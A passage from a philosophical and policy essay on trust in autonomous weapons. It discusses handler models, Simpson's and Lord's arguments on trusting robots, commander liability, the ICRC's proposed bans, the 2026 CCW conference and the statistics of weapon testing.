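Requiring that soldiers understand why a weapon acts may also make it perform worse. Konaev, Huang and Chahal reported in *Trusted Partners* (2021) that the more complex deep-learning systems were generally more accurate than methods with built-in explanations, but harder to explain. A buyer who insisted on an explainable weapon might therefore get one that misidentified more targets. Stating what the army wants is also difficult. Roff notes that an engineer can specify the frequencies on which a device must operate, but has much more trouble writing requirements for a range of possible behaviour.

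British policy partly follows these approaches. According to the training card, JSP 936 requires suitably qualified staff and continuous assessment throughout a system's life, and it emphasises explainable design. An army could do all of this without giving any soldier a lasting relationship with a particular machine.

### Wood's dog handlers

Wood bases his whole account on such a relationship. In *The Robot Dogs of War*, Baker (2021) had already compared autonomous weapons with military working dogs and with mercenaries. Wood is less interested in what an autonomous weapon is than in how armies should organise the people around it. He wants armies to stop calling those people "users" and to treat them as handlers.

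Wood prefers comparing autonomous weapons to dogs over two other comparisons. Some philosophers and lawyers have likened the weapons to child soldiers, who can kill but whom we hesitate to hold responsible. Wood thinks the serious wrong of using child soldiers taints this comparison, and that frightened children are far less predictable than any weapon an army should deploy. Military writers often describe people and machines working as one as centaurs, which are half human and half horse. Wood grants that this image has helped improve teamwork, but a centaur has no separate animal part that might run off and hurt someone. The main worry about autonomous weapons is that they may do something their operators did not intend while nobody is watching. Trusting an extension of oneself also differs from trusting something that acts at a distance.

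A combat assault dog is a good comparison for an autonomous weapon because its handler can train it rigorously and come to depend on it, although he cannot see into its mind and it may still disobey. Its body limits what it can do, as hardware limits a machine, and its training shapes how it does it. Wood imagines telling two Labradors to fetch something. The one trained for hunting bolts after the object, paying little attention to obstacles, while the one trained to guide a blind person first makes sure its owner is safe. Both fetch the object, so a record of successful fetches would not show this difference.

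Wood would involve the handler throughout the machine's life. The handler should learn what data the developers train it on, see the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. He compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. After a mission, the handler should help technicians find out what went wrong and have some say in how they retrain the system.

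### Familiarity and transparency

Much writing on military AI treats transparency as a condition of trust. For example, Cools and Maathuis (2024) stress in *Trust or Bust* that systems must be both reliable and transparent. Wood argues that trust has never required transparency, since people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. His earlier *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* held that an opaque system can be highly reliable, as dogs and human soldiers are.

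In his view, familiarity with a machine builds more trust than understanding why it acts. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what it is. A well-trained handler would have similar intuitions about an autonomous weapon and could use them when there was no time to study an explanation.

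Wood also has reservations about software that explains its own decisions. People have to trust an explanation before it can help them, and a misleading one may damage trust more than no explanation would. Without an explanation, it is at least clear that the human must judge. Wood leaves open whether explanations would help a handler who already knows the system predict it better or would dull her intuition, and he says that only research on real teams can settle the question. Konaev and colleagues describe a study that gives transparency some support. Participants worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and they understood it best when it displayed its intent, logic and likely outcome.

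The example of the pet owner is weakened by Wood's concession in a note that familiarity may not translate directly into good prediction, that some technical knowledge is also necessary, and that owners do not always predict their animals as well as others do. An owner who trusts a dog more than an expert does, but predicts its behaviour less well, is a fair example of over-trust. Wood says that owners can still tell when something is "off". This is useful, but an owner may notice it without knowing how the dog will treat a visiting child.

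Handlers also need feedback to correct their intuition. A tank commander who suspects a faulty gearbox soon finds out whether he was right. The handler of a munition may never learn who was standing beside the radar it destroyed, so she could release it many times and grow more confident without her judgment improving. Wood's demand that handlers try to break the system in training matters because instructors can tell them the right answer there.

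### What the handler answers for

Wood holds the handler responsible for what the machine does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the dog's mistakes and must allow for them when deciding when to take off its muzzle. An officer may order an attack, but the handler must judge whether using the system would be lawful in the current conditions, and must halt the strike if it would endanger civilians too much. For example, a handler who has twice seen her munition mistake the antenna on a delivery van for a radar should refuse an officer's order to release it over a market town.

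This makes it clear whom to blame, but it may be unfair. McFarland observes that people who develop AI usually talk about making it trustworthy, while lawyers ask whether humans can control it. Trust implies some uncertainty about what the system will do. Wood's handler controls the weapon until she releases it, and afterwards may only be able to trust it. If a supplier had secretly corrupted the training data, it would be strange to blame her for the result the way Simpson and Müller blame an engineer for bad concrete. Wood's model justifies holding her responsible only if the army has really let her take part in the training, testing and repair, because otherwise she would lack the knowledge she needed to avoid blame.

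### Where a weapon is unlike a dog

Wood himself discusses several differences between dogs and autonomous weapons. A dog that misjudges a situation can hurt the people near it, but networked weapons can share an error and repeat it across a large force. Dogs make mistakes through fear or frenzy, often set off by something in the moment. A machine's mistake may come from bad data, faulty code or enemy jamming, and may be the first sign of a defect in every copy. A machine's handler therefore has to look for different warning signs.

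Dogs can also show sincerity, and Wood doubts that a machine could. *Human-dog trust and cohesion within French military canine teams*, a study based on interviews with 16 French Army handlers, found that they attributed their trust to their bond with the dog, their knowledge of it, its reliability after training and the success of their missions. Knowledge and reliability have fairly obvious counterparts in a machine, but the bond may not. The interviews show how handlers explain their trust, not whether that trust is justified.

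Loitering munitions pose another problem for Wood, who wants handlers who can sense that something is wrong and intervene before it is too late. A dog handler may be able to see the animal hesitate and call it back, but a munition may be out of sight within a minute of launch and beyond radio contact soon after. Danks thinks an off switch would give the enemy something to attack, so he would have a human decide before the mission whether to launch the weapon, and he accepts that nobody may be able to recall it. The handler would then use her skill almost entirely in making that decision. She also could not get to know an individual munition, since it destroys itself in its first attack, so she would have to know the software that all the munitions share.

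### A new theatre or a new version

A dog is still familiar to its handler when it returns from leave, but a software update can change how every munition behaves overnight. Konaev and colleagues warn that some advanced systems keep learning after they enter service, so nobody should treat their trustworthiness as permanent. The Pentagon's directive calls for new tests after changes, but a test report does not restore a handler's feel for the system. She must either train with each new version, which slows the response to an enemy who keeps adapting, or go into battle with intuitions formed on an earlier one.

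Software can become unfamiliar even when nobody has changed it. Roff gives the example of a system trained in Mountain View, California, that an army then moves from the desert to the jungle, where its sensors pick up things it has never encountered. Rust, salt and sand can also degrade the sensors, and there may be nobody on hand to test the system after a repair.

To deal with updates, Wood proposes including handlers in repair and retraining, which should work where the changes are few enough for them to keep up. On new surroundings, he replies that a person who truly knows a system also knows that she cannot be sure how it will behave there. This is sensible advice, but it weakens the view considerably, because Roff and Danks wanted deeper trust *because* war produces novel contexts in which prediction fails. If a handler mostly learns from familiarity not to rely on the weapon in such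 contexts, she has no more trust there than the equipment view would allow. She may be much better at recognising changed conditions than someone with only a manual, which is valuable, particularly since Danks thinks machines are poor at this. But an army that needed a weapon for the unfamiliar jungle would still not have one it could trust.

### Attachment and over-trust

Working closely with a machine can also make people too fond of it. Wood recalls news reports from 2009 about American bomb-disposal soldiers. One soldier, in tears, brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though armies use such machines partly to spare people those risks.

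Wood suggests letting handlers work with a particular program, which technicians would load into a drone or vehicle shortly before a mission. The handler could then lose the vehicle without losing the program she knows. This might well stop her from running through gunfire to save the vehicle. But she could become attached to the program instead, and defend its record when the evidence favors replacing it. Wood partly invites this attachment, because he wants handlers to *view* the system as a teammate, whether or not it is really an agent, and hopes for a camaraderie that outlasts the battle. He also wants them to remember that it is not an agent. He says armies will have to keep working at that balance and may never find a final solution.

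Operators can over-trust a system without feeling affection for it. Konaev and colleagues report evidence that training can make people less complacent by teaching them how often a system fails, but can also make them over-rely on it as they get used to it. In April 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation, which their training and exercises had reinforced. The exercises had also given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles. Wood's handlers, who would spend part of their training trying to make the system fail, should have a better idea of its weaknesses. Wood presents his model as a sketch that still needs experiments, which could test whether this knowledge would outweigh the effect of watching the system succeed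 for months.

### Whether understanding is more than prediction

Suppose the handler avoids all these problems and can say what her munition will do in a street new to both of them. She can then predict its behavior very well, just as the men who know their artillery officer's contempt for the people across the river can predict his, but her trust may still be only predictive in Hollis's sense.

Roff and Danks can accept much of this. In their slides, they deny that these weapons are moral agents or have human beliefs, desires or reasons, so the "values" in their definition of interpersonal trust can hardly be moral commitments and are closer to priorities. On this reading, interpersonal trust differs from predictive trust in how the soldier predicts the weapon's behaviour and how widely that prediction applies. RUSI, a London defence think tank, similarly defines trust in AI as having certain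 expectations of its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. It thinks that building such trust takes changes in command and culture as well as good technology.

Wood goes slightly further and thinks we might reasonably call an opaque system ethical if it always held back when targets were unclear or when it predicted heavy civilian harm, though the word is awkward for a machine. The system would then warrant three of Malle and Ullman's four kinds of trust, lacking only sincerity. But his evidence for calling it ethical would be its record of behaviour, the same sort of evidence that shows it is reliable.

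Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves something out. Viehoff (2023) observes that the most prominent accounts of trust are modelled on trust between people. Donati (2025) rejects both applying such accounts to autonomous agents and completely dismissing trust in such agents, and argues that dealing with them is morally more complex than relying on an inanimate object. That middle position fits the handler's situation reasonably well, though it does not show that the munition has obligations.

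Understanding the munition can still help its handler act rightly. If she knows that it ignores bystanders, she can refuse to release it near the school, and the families there would be depending on her to do so.

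## The view that only people can be trusted to act rightly

The families near the school depend on the handler to keep the munition away, and they can hope that she cares whether their children live. The munition has no such concern. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in "Robots, Trust and War" (2011) that civilians cannot reasonably give robots the fuller sort of trust, because robots lack motives of this kind. He later joined Müller in defending weapons with a low enough error rate. The two positions are compatible, since it might be permissible for an army to use a weapon that local people would be foolish to trust.

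### Simpson's argument from motive

Simpson was writing about counter-insurgency, in which lightly armed fighters hide among civilians. He thinks better weapons cannot win such a war by themselves, because the stronger side also needs the civilians' trust. Suppose a villager knows where insurgents have buried a bomb. If she tells a patrol, she relies on the soldiers to defeat the insurgents eventually and to avoid exposing her until they do. She could not list everything this might require of them.

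Simpson adopts Hollis's distinction and says that she needs normative trust. The soldiers know she is relying on them, and she would feel betrayed if they gave her name away. Her trust is generally rational only if she has good evidence that they have the right attitude. Simpson accepts that people can be trustworthy out of self-interest, affection or a sense of obligation. But he thinks that in the most important and wide-ranging cases, we expect them to act from good character. By this he means at least a stable disposition to find certain things valuable and the competence to act sensibly on it.

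His argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. A force cannot win a counter-insurgency without the rational, normative trust of civilians.
2. In its most important forms, this trust expects a motive grounded in good character.
3. Robots have no such motives and only follow rules, which sometimes lead to perverse results.
4. Civilians therefore cannot rationally trust a force made up mainly of robots.
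5. If robots did acquire such motives, people could care about them and hold them responsible, so sending them to war in our place would no longer spare anyone who matters morally.

Following a rule could have a perverse result in the villager's case. If engineers programmed a robot to guard anyone who reports a bomb, it might park outside her house and so reveal to the whole village that she had informed. We would call this a failure of judgement if a soldier did it.

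Because of the fifth step, engineers cannot answer Simpson simply by promising better machines. Robots appeal to governments because nobody dies when one blows up, but a robot good enough to deserve the villager's trust might be a person, in which case its destruction would be a death.

Simpson also argues that sending robots would make civilians doubt the government that sent them. A government that has put its own soldiers at risk has shown some commitment to the war, whereas a government loses little by abandoning a campaign fought by robots. The villager has good reason to worry about this, because she has to go on living there if the foreigners leave. Simpson finds his conclusion ethically reassuring, because the human suffering war causes helps to keep it a last resort.

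### What carries over to soldiers and commanders

A soldier who fights beside a munition is already committed to the fight, so the army does not have to win him over as it does the villager. He would not necessarily take an expendable machine as a sign of weak commitment, and he may be glad that it can go first. Local troops who fight alongside a foreign robot force are in a different position because, like the villager, they would have to stay behind if it left.

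Even so, the soldier expects things of a comrade that he could not sensibly expect of a munition. He trusts her to come back for him if he is wounded, even when her orders do not mention it. Engineers could build a robot that reliably collects the wounded, but Simpson's objection would still apply to situations that the robot's rules did not cover, where the comrade would come because she cared about him.

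The commander's case is closer to the villager's. When he orders a lieutenant to hold a crossroads, he doesn't add that she must not shell the hospital to do it. He relies on her to know what he left unsaid. Simpson's worry about rule-following applies to any machine that takes such orders, though it matters less when the order leaves little unsaid, such as an order to destroy radars on the open sea.

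Simpson's dilemma also applies, because a commander who could trust a machine exactly as he trusts his lieutenant might have to mourn it as he would mourn her. Wood's proposal to load a familiar program into a drone just before a mission suggests a possible way out. If such a program ever came to matter morally, it might survive the loss of the drone. Simpson's argument therefore depends on whether a stored copy would be the same individual, which is a hard question.

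### Lord's replies

In "Objections to Simpson's argument in 'Robots, Trust and War'" (2019), Carol Lord disputes both of Simpson's arguments. She accepts for the sake of argument that winning civilians over is militarily valuable, although she cites a scholar who found little evidence that it works at the strategic level.

Lord's main reply is that trust rarely rests on known good character, even between people. To know a soldier's character, the villager would have to watch him in many situations over time and understand why he acted as he did. Military discipline makes this harder, because a soldier who behaves well may only be afraid of punishment. Simpson has suggested elsewhere that people can rely on the judgement of others, or on the institutions someone belongs to. Lord answers that the villager would then need grounds for trusting those institutions. Simpson has also said that we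 may presume decency in strangers when a mistake would not matter much, but here a mistake could kill the villager.

This reply succeeds against the claim that trust in character is the *most common* kind. It is weaker against the claim that such trust applies to the widest range of situations, and Lord grants that good character provides assurance even when nobody can specify in advance what the trustee should do. The villager and the families near the radar need this assurance. If the villager cannot get it from foreign soldiers either, perhaps she should not trust soldiers or robots very much.

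Lord also questions what Simpson means by character. If character only requires having stable priorities and acting sensibly on them, engineers could arguably give it to a robot already. If it requires more, the villager may think many soldiers lack it, because their values differ from hers. Simpson's best answer is probably to stress the word "sensibly". A robot may rank civilian safety above speed and still not notice that its presence outside a house endangers the woman inside.

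She adds that people might not even want soldiers to have good character. A villager may want soldiers to shoot insurgents on sight, while a soldier of good character might hesitate and try to capture them. That is true, but it does not much strengthen the case for robots, because the same villager would presumably want the soldier to hesitate if the suspect were her son.

Lord suggests that trust can rest on a role or relationship instead of character. She trusts her regular mechanic because he is competent and has made a commitment to her, though she does not know whether he is a good man. He knows that she relies on him, and she would feel betrayed if he did a bad job. This seems right about much ordinary trust. A robot could do the mechanic's work, but present robots do not understand that they have made a commitment to anyone. Lord concedes that people may therefore only be relying on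 robots rather than trusting them, and that this would change only if robots developed further. So the argument from roles supports trust in soldiers and the forces that send them, but not yet in robots.

Trust based on self-interest also does not extend to munitions. A soldier may spare the villager because he fears a court martial, but a munition cannot fear anything. The villager may still have grounds to trust the people who launch it, because they can fear punishment for breaking the rules.

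The institution is the strongest of Lord's alternatives. She points out that soldiers do not choose the war's aims or the rules they fight under, so what happens to civilians depends largely on the force's decisions. The villager might trust a force that publishes its rules, investigates deaths and pays compensation, whether it sends people or machines. But these practices give the villager a reason to trust the people who run the force. This supports Simpson's view that only people can be trusted in this way, although it undermines his prediction that a robot force must fail.

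Lord's last reply on this point is that people may trust robots whatever the robots are like. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA did little more than turn users' own phrases back on them, yet his secretary confided sensitive personal information to it. But Simpson was asking when trust is *rational*, and the secretary's confidence in a program that understood nothing does not answer that question. Lord says that, given the little they know, civilians might rationally trust a machine that carries a terrible hidden risk. This is worrying, and an army that exploited it would be deceiving the people whose trust it needs.

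On the fifth step, Lord suggests that moral status may come in degrees. A robot that could weigh a few values within one role might deserve some trust and still matter less than a human being, so sending it instead of a person would still have a moral benefit. This weakens the dilemma, though the trust would extend only to that role.

Lord's reply to Simpson's argument about commitment is stronger. Robots might convince civilians that a force will stay, because a government that loses no soldiers faces less pressure at home to withdraw. If robots were more competent than soldiers, civilians might even resent a government that withheld the robots. Lord says only empirical research could show how civilians would interpret a decision to use robots. Until someone does that research, Simpson's claim is a plausible guess.

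### Trust in the people behind the machine

If Simpson is right about motives, people who say they trust a munition may really be trusting its designers, testers and commanders. Similarly, the philosopher Gloria Origgi holds that someone who trusts a bridge not to crumble is trusting the people who built it and those who maintain it. But Nickel's point about the car and its manufacturer applies here too. The designers are not there to turn the munition away when it comes upon the school, so the families rely on the munition itself to turn away, even if they blame the designers when it dives at it.

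Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes users as depending directly on a piece of technology and indirectly trusting the engineers who "stand behind" it, most of whom they never meet. This indirect trust becomes visible after a disaster. In 1907, a bridge under construction near Quebec City collapsed and killed dozens of workers. Much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had extended an existing type of design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing. The public lost confidence in engineers generally, and many newly certified Canadian engineers still pledge their responsibility to society and receive a ring as a reminder.

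This account suits the munition well because a civilian can say that somebody *ought* to have thought of the school without supposing that the munition ought to have cared. It also explains how a list of programmed restraints could support more than a prediction. If engineers added those restraints because they were thinking of the people below, their work expresses the concern that people expect when they trust normatively, although the munition has none.

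It is less clear whom to trust. Nickel observes that after recent failures, such as Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, people distrusted companies and government overseers instead of or as well as engineers. Governments have taken on more responsibility for technological risk, which large firms and auditors now help manage. A munition may involve separate suppliers for its sensor and software, a test agency, an approving official and a commander. Each might do a careful job without anyone having considered the possibility of a radar beside a school.

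Civilians in the enemy's country are also outside the relationship that Nickel describes. Engineers' professional codes commit them not to harm society or the users of their products, but the user of a munition is the army that fires it. Civilians under its flight path can expect its engineers to take them into account only if the engineers' duty to society includes enemy civilians. The laws of war give the attacking side duties to these civilians, so they have better reason to look to the commander than to the engineers.

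### Control in place of trust

Diplomats and lawyers mostly avoid the question of whom or what to trust by asking who controls the weapon. Engineers prefer to speak of trust. McFarland's *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* illustrates this with a model in which a person and an AI system have a kind of contract. The system has to do a specified thing in specified circumstances, such as steering a munition from one place to another, and the user should trust it to the extent that it can do so. Although the model uses the word "contract", this is predictive trust, because the system has made no promise.

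According to McFarland, the chairperson of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons wrote in 2021 that effective human control need not be direct and manual. Measures to secure it might specify how predictable a weapon must be, how well its users must understand it and whether they can switch it off. Simpson and Müller, and Roff and Danks, offered predictability and understanding as grounds for trust. A diplomat who asks for control in this sense is therefore partly asking for a weapon that people could trust predictively.

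McFarland draws on research on organisations for two accounts of how trust and control relate. In the first, they are substitutes, so the less we trust someone, the more we have to control them. In the second, they can strengthen each other. For example, a handler who can recall her munition may be willing to use it often enough to learn when she can trust it.

McFarland suggests that the law should set limits on what a weapon does and interfere as little as possible with how its makers meet them. Designers should then ensure that operators never need to trust the system beyond those limits. If the law confined a munition to a stretch of sea for half an hour, its operator would have to trust it to choose well among the ships there, but not to stay out of the harbour. This is sensible where the limit is an area, a period or a type of target. Proportionality is harder, because whether harm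 is excessive depends on what the munition finds. He acknowledges that lawmakers would have to write the limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines, which would affect weapons reviews and accountability.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the stricter view that human decisions at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while a weapon is in use. It adds that armed forces may have to design autonomous weapons to work at human speed. On this view, a commander who checks a valley at dawn and releases a munition to operate until noon has not kept control of it, even if he set its limits carefully.

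### What a commander answers for

The law already requires people to do some of the things that Simpson would trust only people to do. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to choose weapons and methods so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality as binding.

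The commander therefore answers for his own decision to use the munition, judged on the information reasonably available to him. If he knows that a school full of children is beside the radar and that the munition will attack regardless, he breaks the law by launching, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that the munition chose the target. If he checked carefully and had no reasonable way to learn about the school, the children's deaths do not by themselves make him guilty. If he releases the munition over a town without checking what is there, he has probably failed in his duty to take precautions, even if it happens to hit a radar in an empty field.

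Criminal guilt is harder to establish than a breach of these rules. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person who launched it knew that the civilian harm would be *clearly* excessive. A careless commander may therefore escape that charge, though his own army could still discipline him.

Commanders can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. This rule fits a munition badly because a munition cannot intend anything, so when it dives on the school there may be no crime for the commander to have failed to prevent. This is one form of the gap that worried Sparrow. The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, but paying it does not identify anyone who should have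 acted differently.

In 2019 the parties to the UN's convention on conventional weapons endorsed guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One principle is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Existing law requires a commander to judge well when to use a munition, but doesn't require him to believe that the munition itself is good. That should give civilians some reason to trust him, if only because he could be punished for judging badly, though the reason is weak when the only court likely to try him belongs to his own side.

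### Against whom

When armed forces write about trust, they seldom begin with those civilians. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of British, American and Australian military documents, argues that the language of trust helps armed forces develop and adopt robots, autonomous systems and AI. It cites a Pentagon advisory board that called trust "core" to the department's success in adopting autonomy more widely. Armed forces want their own personnel to be willing to use the technology, the public at home to accept it, and allies to have confidence in it, but this list leaves out the people the weapons will threaten.

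The study builds on Maja Zehfuss, who argues that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war and even made it more violent. On this account, talk of trust works similarly, because it assumes that "we" will build trustworthy machines and fight virtuously with them while the enemy will not. This pushes aside the question of whom "we" will use them against and for what purposes. The study cites Israel's use of AI in Gaza as strengthening these arguments. The systems it names, including Lavender, are generally described as decision-support systems, so they are poor evidence about autonomous weapons. But they do show that a force can rely on a system while the people under attack have no say in whether it should.

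A procurement official could reply that the laws of war deliberately separate how an army fights from whether it should be fighting, and that a manual on reliable software is not the place to justify a future war. That is partly right, but who is at risk also affects how an army should fight. A munition that is acceptable against a fleet may be unacceptable in an occupied town, and an assessment that leaves out the town won't show this. The criticism also applies to writers who want deeper trust. Roff and Danks ask what soldiers need to trust a weapon, but a platoon could understand its munition perfectly and still use it in an unjust war.

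Simpson at least avoids this fault, since civilians' trust is his whole subject. But he treats it as something an army needs in order to win, whereas the families near the radar have a claim on the attacker whether or not he needs their help.

### The Red Cross's two bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes civilians' claims central to its treaty proposals. It asks states for two bans and a set of restrictions. One ban would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, notably because such weapons are indiscriminate. This ban rests on a predictive ground that supporters of the equipment view could mostly accept, though the demand for explanation brings it closer to Roff and Danks's view.

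The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC justifies it partly on ethical grounds, "to safeguard humanity", and partly by the legal protection of civilians and of soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The legal argument is largely predictive, because it depends on how well a machine can recognise a soldier who is surrendering, while the ethical argument applies whatever the machine's error rate. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* holds that concerns about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. A report for the RCRC Conference (2022), a gathering of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, objected that such weapons would effectively replace human decisions about the life and death of other humans with sensors and software.

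The ICRC does not put this in terms of trust, but the idea is close to Simpson's. Unlike a machine, a person who decides whether to kill someone can take him into account. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian report that relays the Guardian, reports that Cordula Droege, an ICRC director, called the targeting of people by machines a moral line that nobody may cross. She added that the ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

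The ethical ground is hard to defend if a machine guarding a front line would wrongly kill fewer people than human sentries do. Simpson and Müller would count this strongly in the machine's favour, while the ICRC would still ban it, and some people might die as a result. The ICRC can reply that no such machine exists or is likely to, but that is a predictive argument. On the ethical ground alone, it has to argue that being killed by a machine is a wrong serious enough to outweigh some additional deaths. A critic may also doubt how much consideration soldiers give their targets now, since a gunner who shells a trench never sees the men inside it. Still, he could refuse to fire if he learned that they wanted to surrender, and he might refuse out of pity even if nobody had ordered him to stop.

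The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is also unclear, because a weapon that targets tanks kills their crews but counts as targeting only objects.

The munition in the school example targets radars, so the second ban would not apply to it. It would fall under the restrictions that the ICRC (2026) set out in March for all other autonomous weapons. These would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation, and would require humans to supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it. They would also allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under that rule, using the munition against radars in a town would be unlawful even if it could recognise a school.

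### What the November 2026 conference agreed

States discussed these proposals at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), but the conference did not agree to do so. Anews reported that the convention's group of governmental experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028.

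Press accounts differ on how significant this is. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) described 128 countries as agreeing to open formal negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Both accounts can be right if the experts may draft a text without any commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

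The conference did not settle either of the ICRC's proposed bans. The experts had agreed beforehand on elements of a possible text, but American and Russian delegates had already secured the removal of a requirement for predictable and safe operation. If that requirement does not return, the instrument may lack even the minimum predictability the ICRC wants. The ban on targeting people looks even harder to obtain, since a state that resists a duty to make its weapons predictable is unlikely to accept a ban on some predictable ones.

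Under the convention's consensus rule, a single country can block a proposal. More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations when it came before a committee of the UN General Assembly. ABC Color named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding text. Some governments argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. If so, civilians' protection depends mainly on how commanders carry out their existing duties and on whether their own states punish them when they don't.

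Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Opponents could not block a treaty there, but they would not have to join it.

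## Whether testing can show that a weapon is predictable

The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, while Simpson and Müller would permit those with a low enough failure rate. Applying either standard requires finding out how a weapon will behave before an army relies on it. The obvious method is to test the weapon many times and count the failures. Enough trials can show fairly well how often it fails on a test range, but it is much harder to know how far that result holds in a war.

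### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a loitering munition has a fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone launches it, where failing means attacking something it should not. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, the munition has about a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so ten trials without a failure do little to rule out a failure rate that high.

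By convention, testers often rule out any failure rate that would have given the munition less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. When *n* is large, it is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Roughly |
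|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 in 4 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 in 17 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 330 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 |

Two munitions turned away from all fifty mock schools. This is limited evidence that they reliably avoid schools, because a munition that dived at one school in every 18 would still have about a 6% chance of matching their record.

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,740 trials, because a weapon that fails too often is more likely to get through a given number of trials with at most one failure than with none. Starting again and reporting only the second run would be cheating, since even a bad weapon will eventually complete a run without a failure if it is tested often enough. For the same reason, a buyer should be wary of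 choosing the one design out of many that had no failures. If twenty designs each had a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, on average one of them would get through 2,995 trials without a failure.

Comparing a weapon with human crews can take even more trials. In the earlier example, munition A wrongly killed 15 civilians per 1,000 attacks and the crews killed 20. If each death came from a separate attack and the crews' rate were known exactly, testers would need roughly 4,400 trials for a four-in-five chance of showing, with the same 95% confidence, that the munition was safer. They could not use real civilians, so they would have to use mannequins or simulated people and hope that the munition responded to them as it would to real people.

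### The assumption behind the number

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and testers sample them from the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. If testers fly a munition at the same plywood radar 3,000 times on clear mornings, they learn a lot about how it performs in that situation, but for most other situations their evidence is closer to what a single trial would provide.

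Clean trials limit the estimated failure rate only for the conditions they cover. Suppose testers vary their 2,995 clean trials properly but never test in smoke or snow, where a fifth of wartime attacks take place. The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 then applies only to the other four-fifths. The trials set no limit for the untested fifth, so they are consistent with an overall failure rate slightly above 20%. An engineer who knows how the sensor works may have good reason to think the rate is far lower. But then much of the confidence comes from her understanding of the machine, as Roff and Danks would expect, and the number of clean trials contributes less than it seems to.

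In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) describes autonomous systems as brittle. He argues that they may outperform people under normal conditions but may fail badly in conditions they were not programmed for, because they cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense. If he is right, a weapon's performance in tested conditions may be a poor guide to its performance just outside them. Systems have become much more adaptable since 2016, which weakens the claim that they can only follow instructions, but a more adaptable system also has more possible behaviours to test.

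### What war changes

Terrain and weather can change a weapon's failure rate, as in Wood's example of the jamming rifle. An enemy is a bigger problem because, as Danks warned, enemies look for failures deliberately. A pattern of reflections that fools a munition might turn up by chance once in 10,000 flights over a test range. An enemy who discovers that pattern can paint it on every roof in a town. The munition will then fail nearly every time it flies there, even though nothing inside it has changed.

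Armies can ask a team to play the enemy during trials, and such teams find weaknesses that ordinary trials miss. But their attempts are not a random sample of what a future enemy will try. If a team spends a month trying to trick a munition and fails, that shows the munition can withstand that team for a month, but the result can't be converted into a failure rate.

Testing is also difficult because conditions can combine in many ways. Scharre argues that as a system becomes more complex, the possible interactions among its parts and with its surroundings become too numerous for anyone to verify its behaviour in all of them. If ten features of a mission, such as the weather, the jamming and the other aircraft nearby, can each take four values, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each one once would take 350 times as many trials as the 2,995 above. Testers don't need to try every combination,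 because most differences will not matter, but they have to know which differences do.

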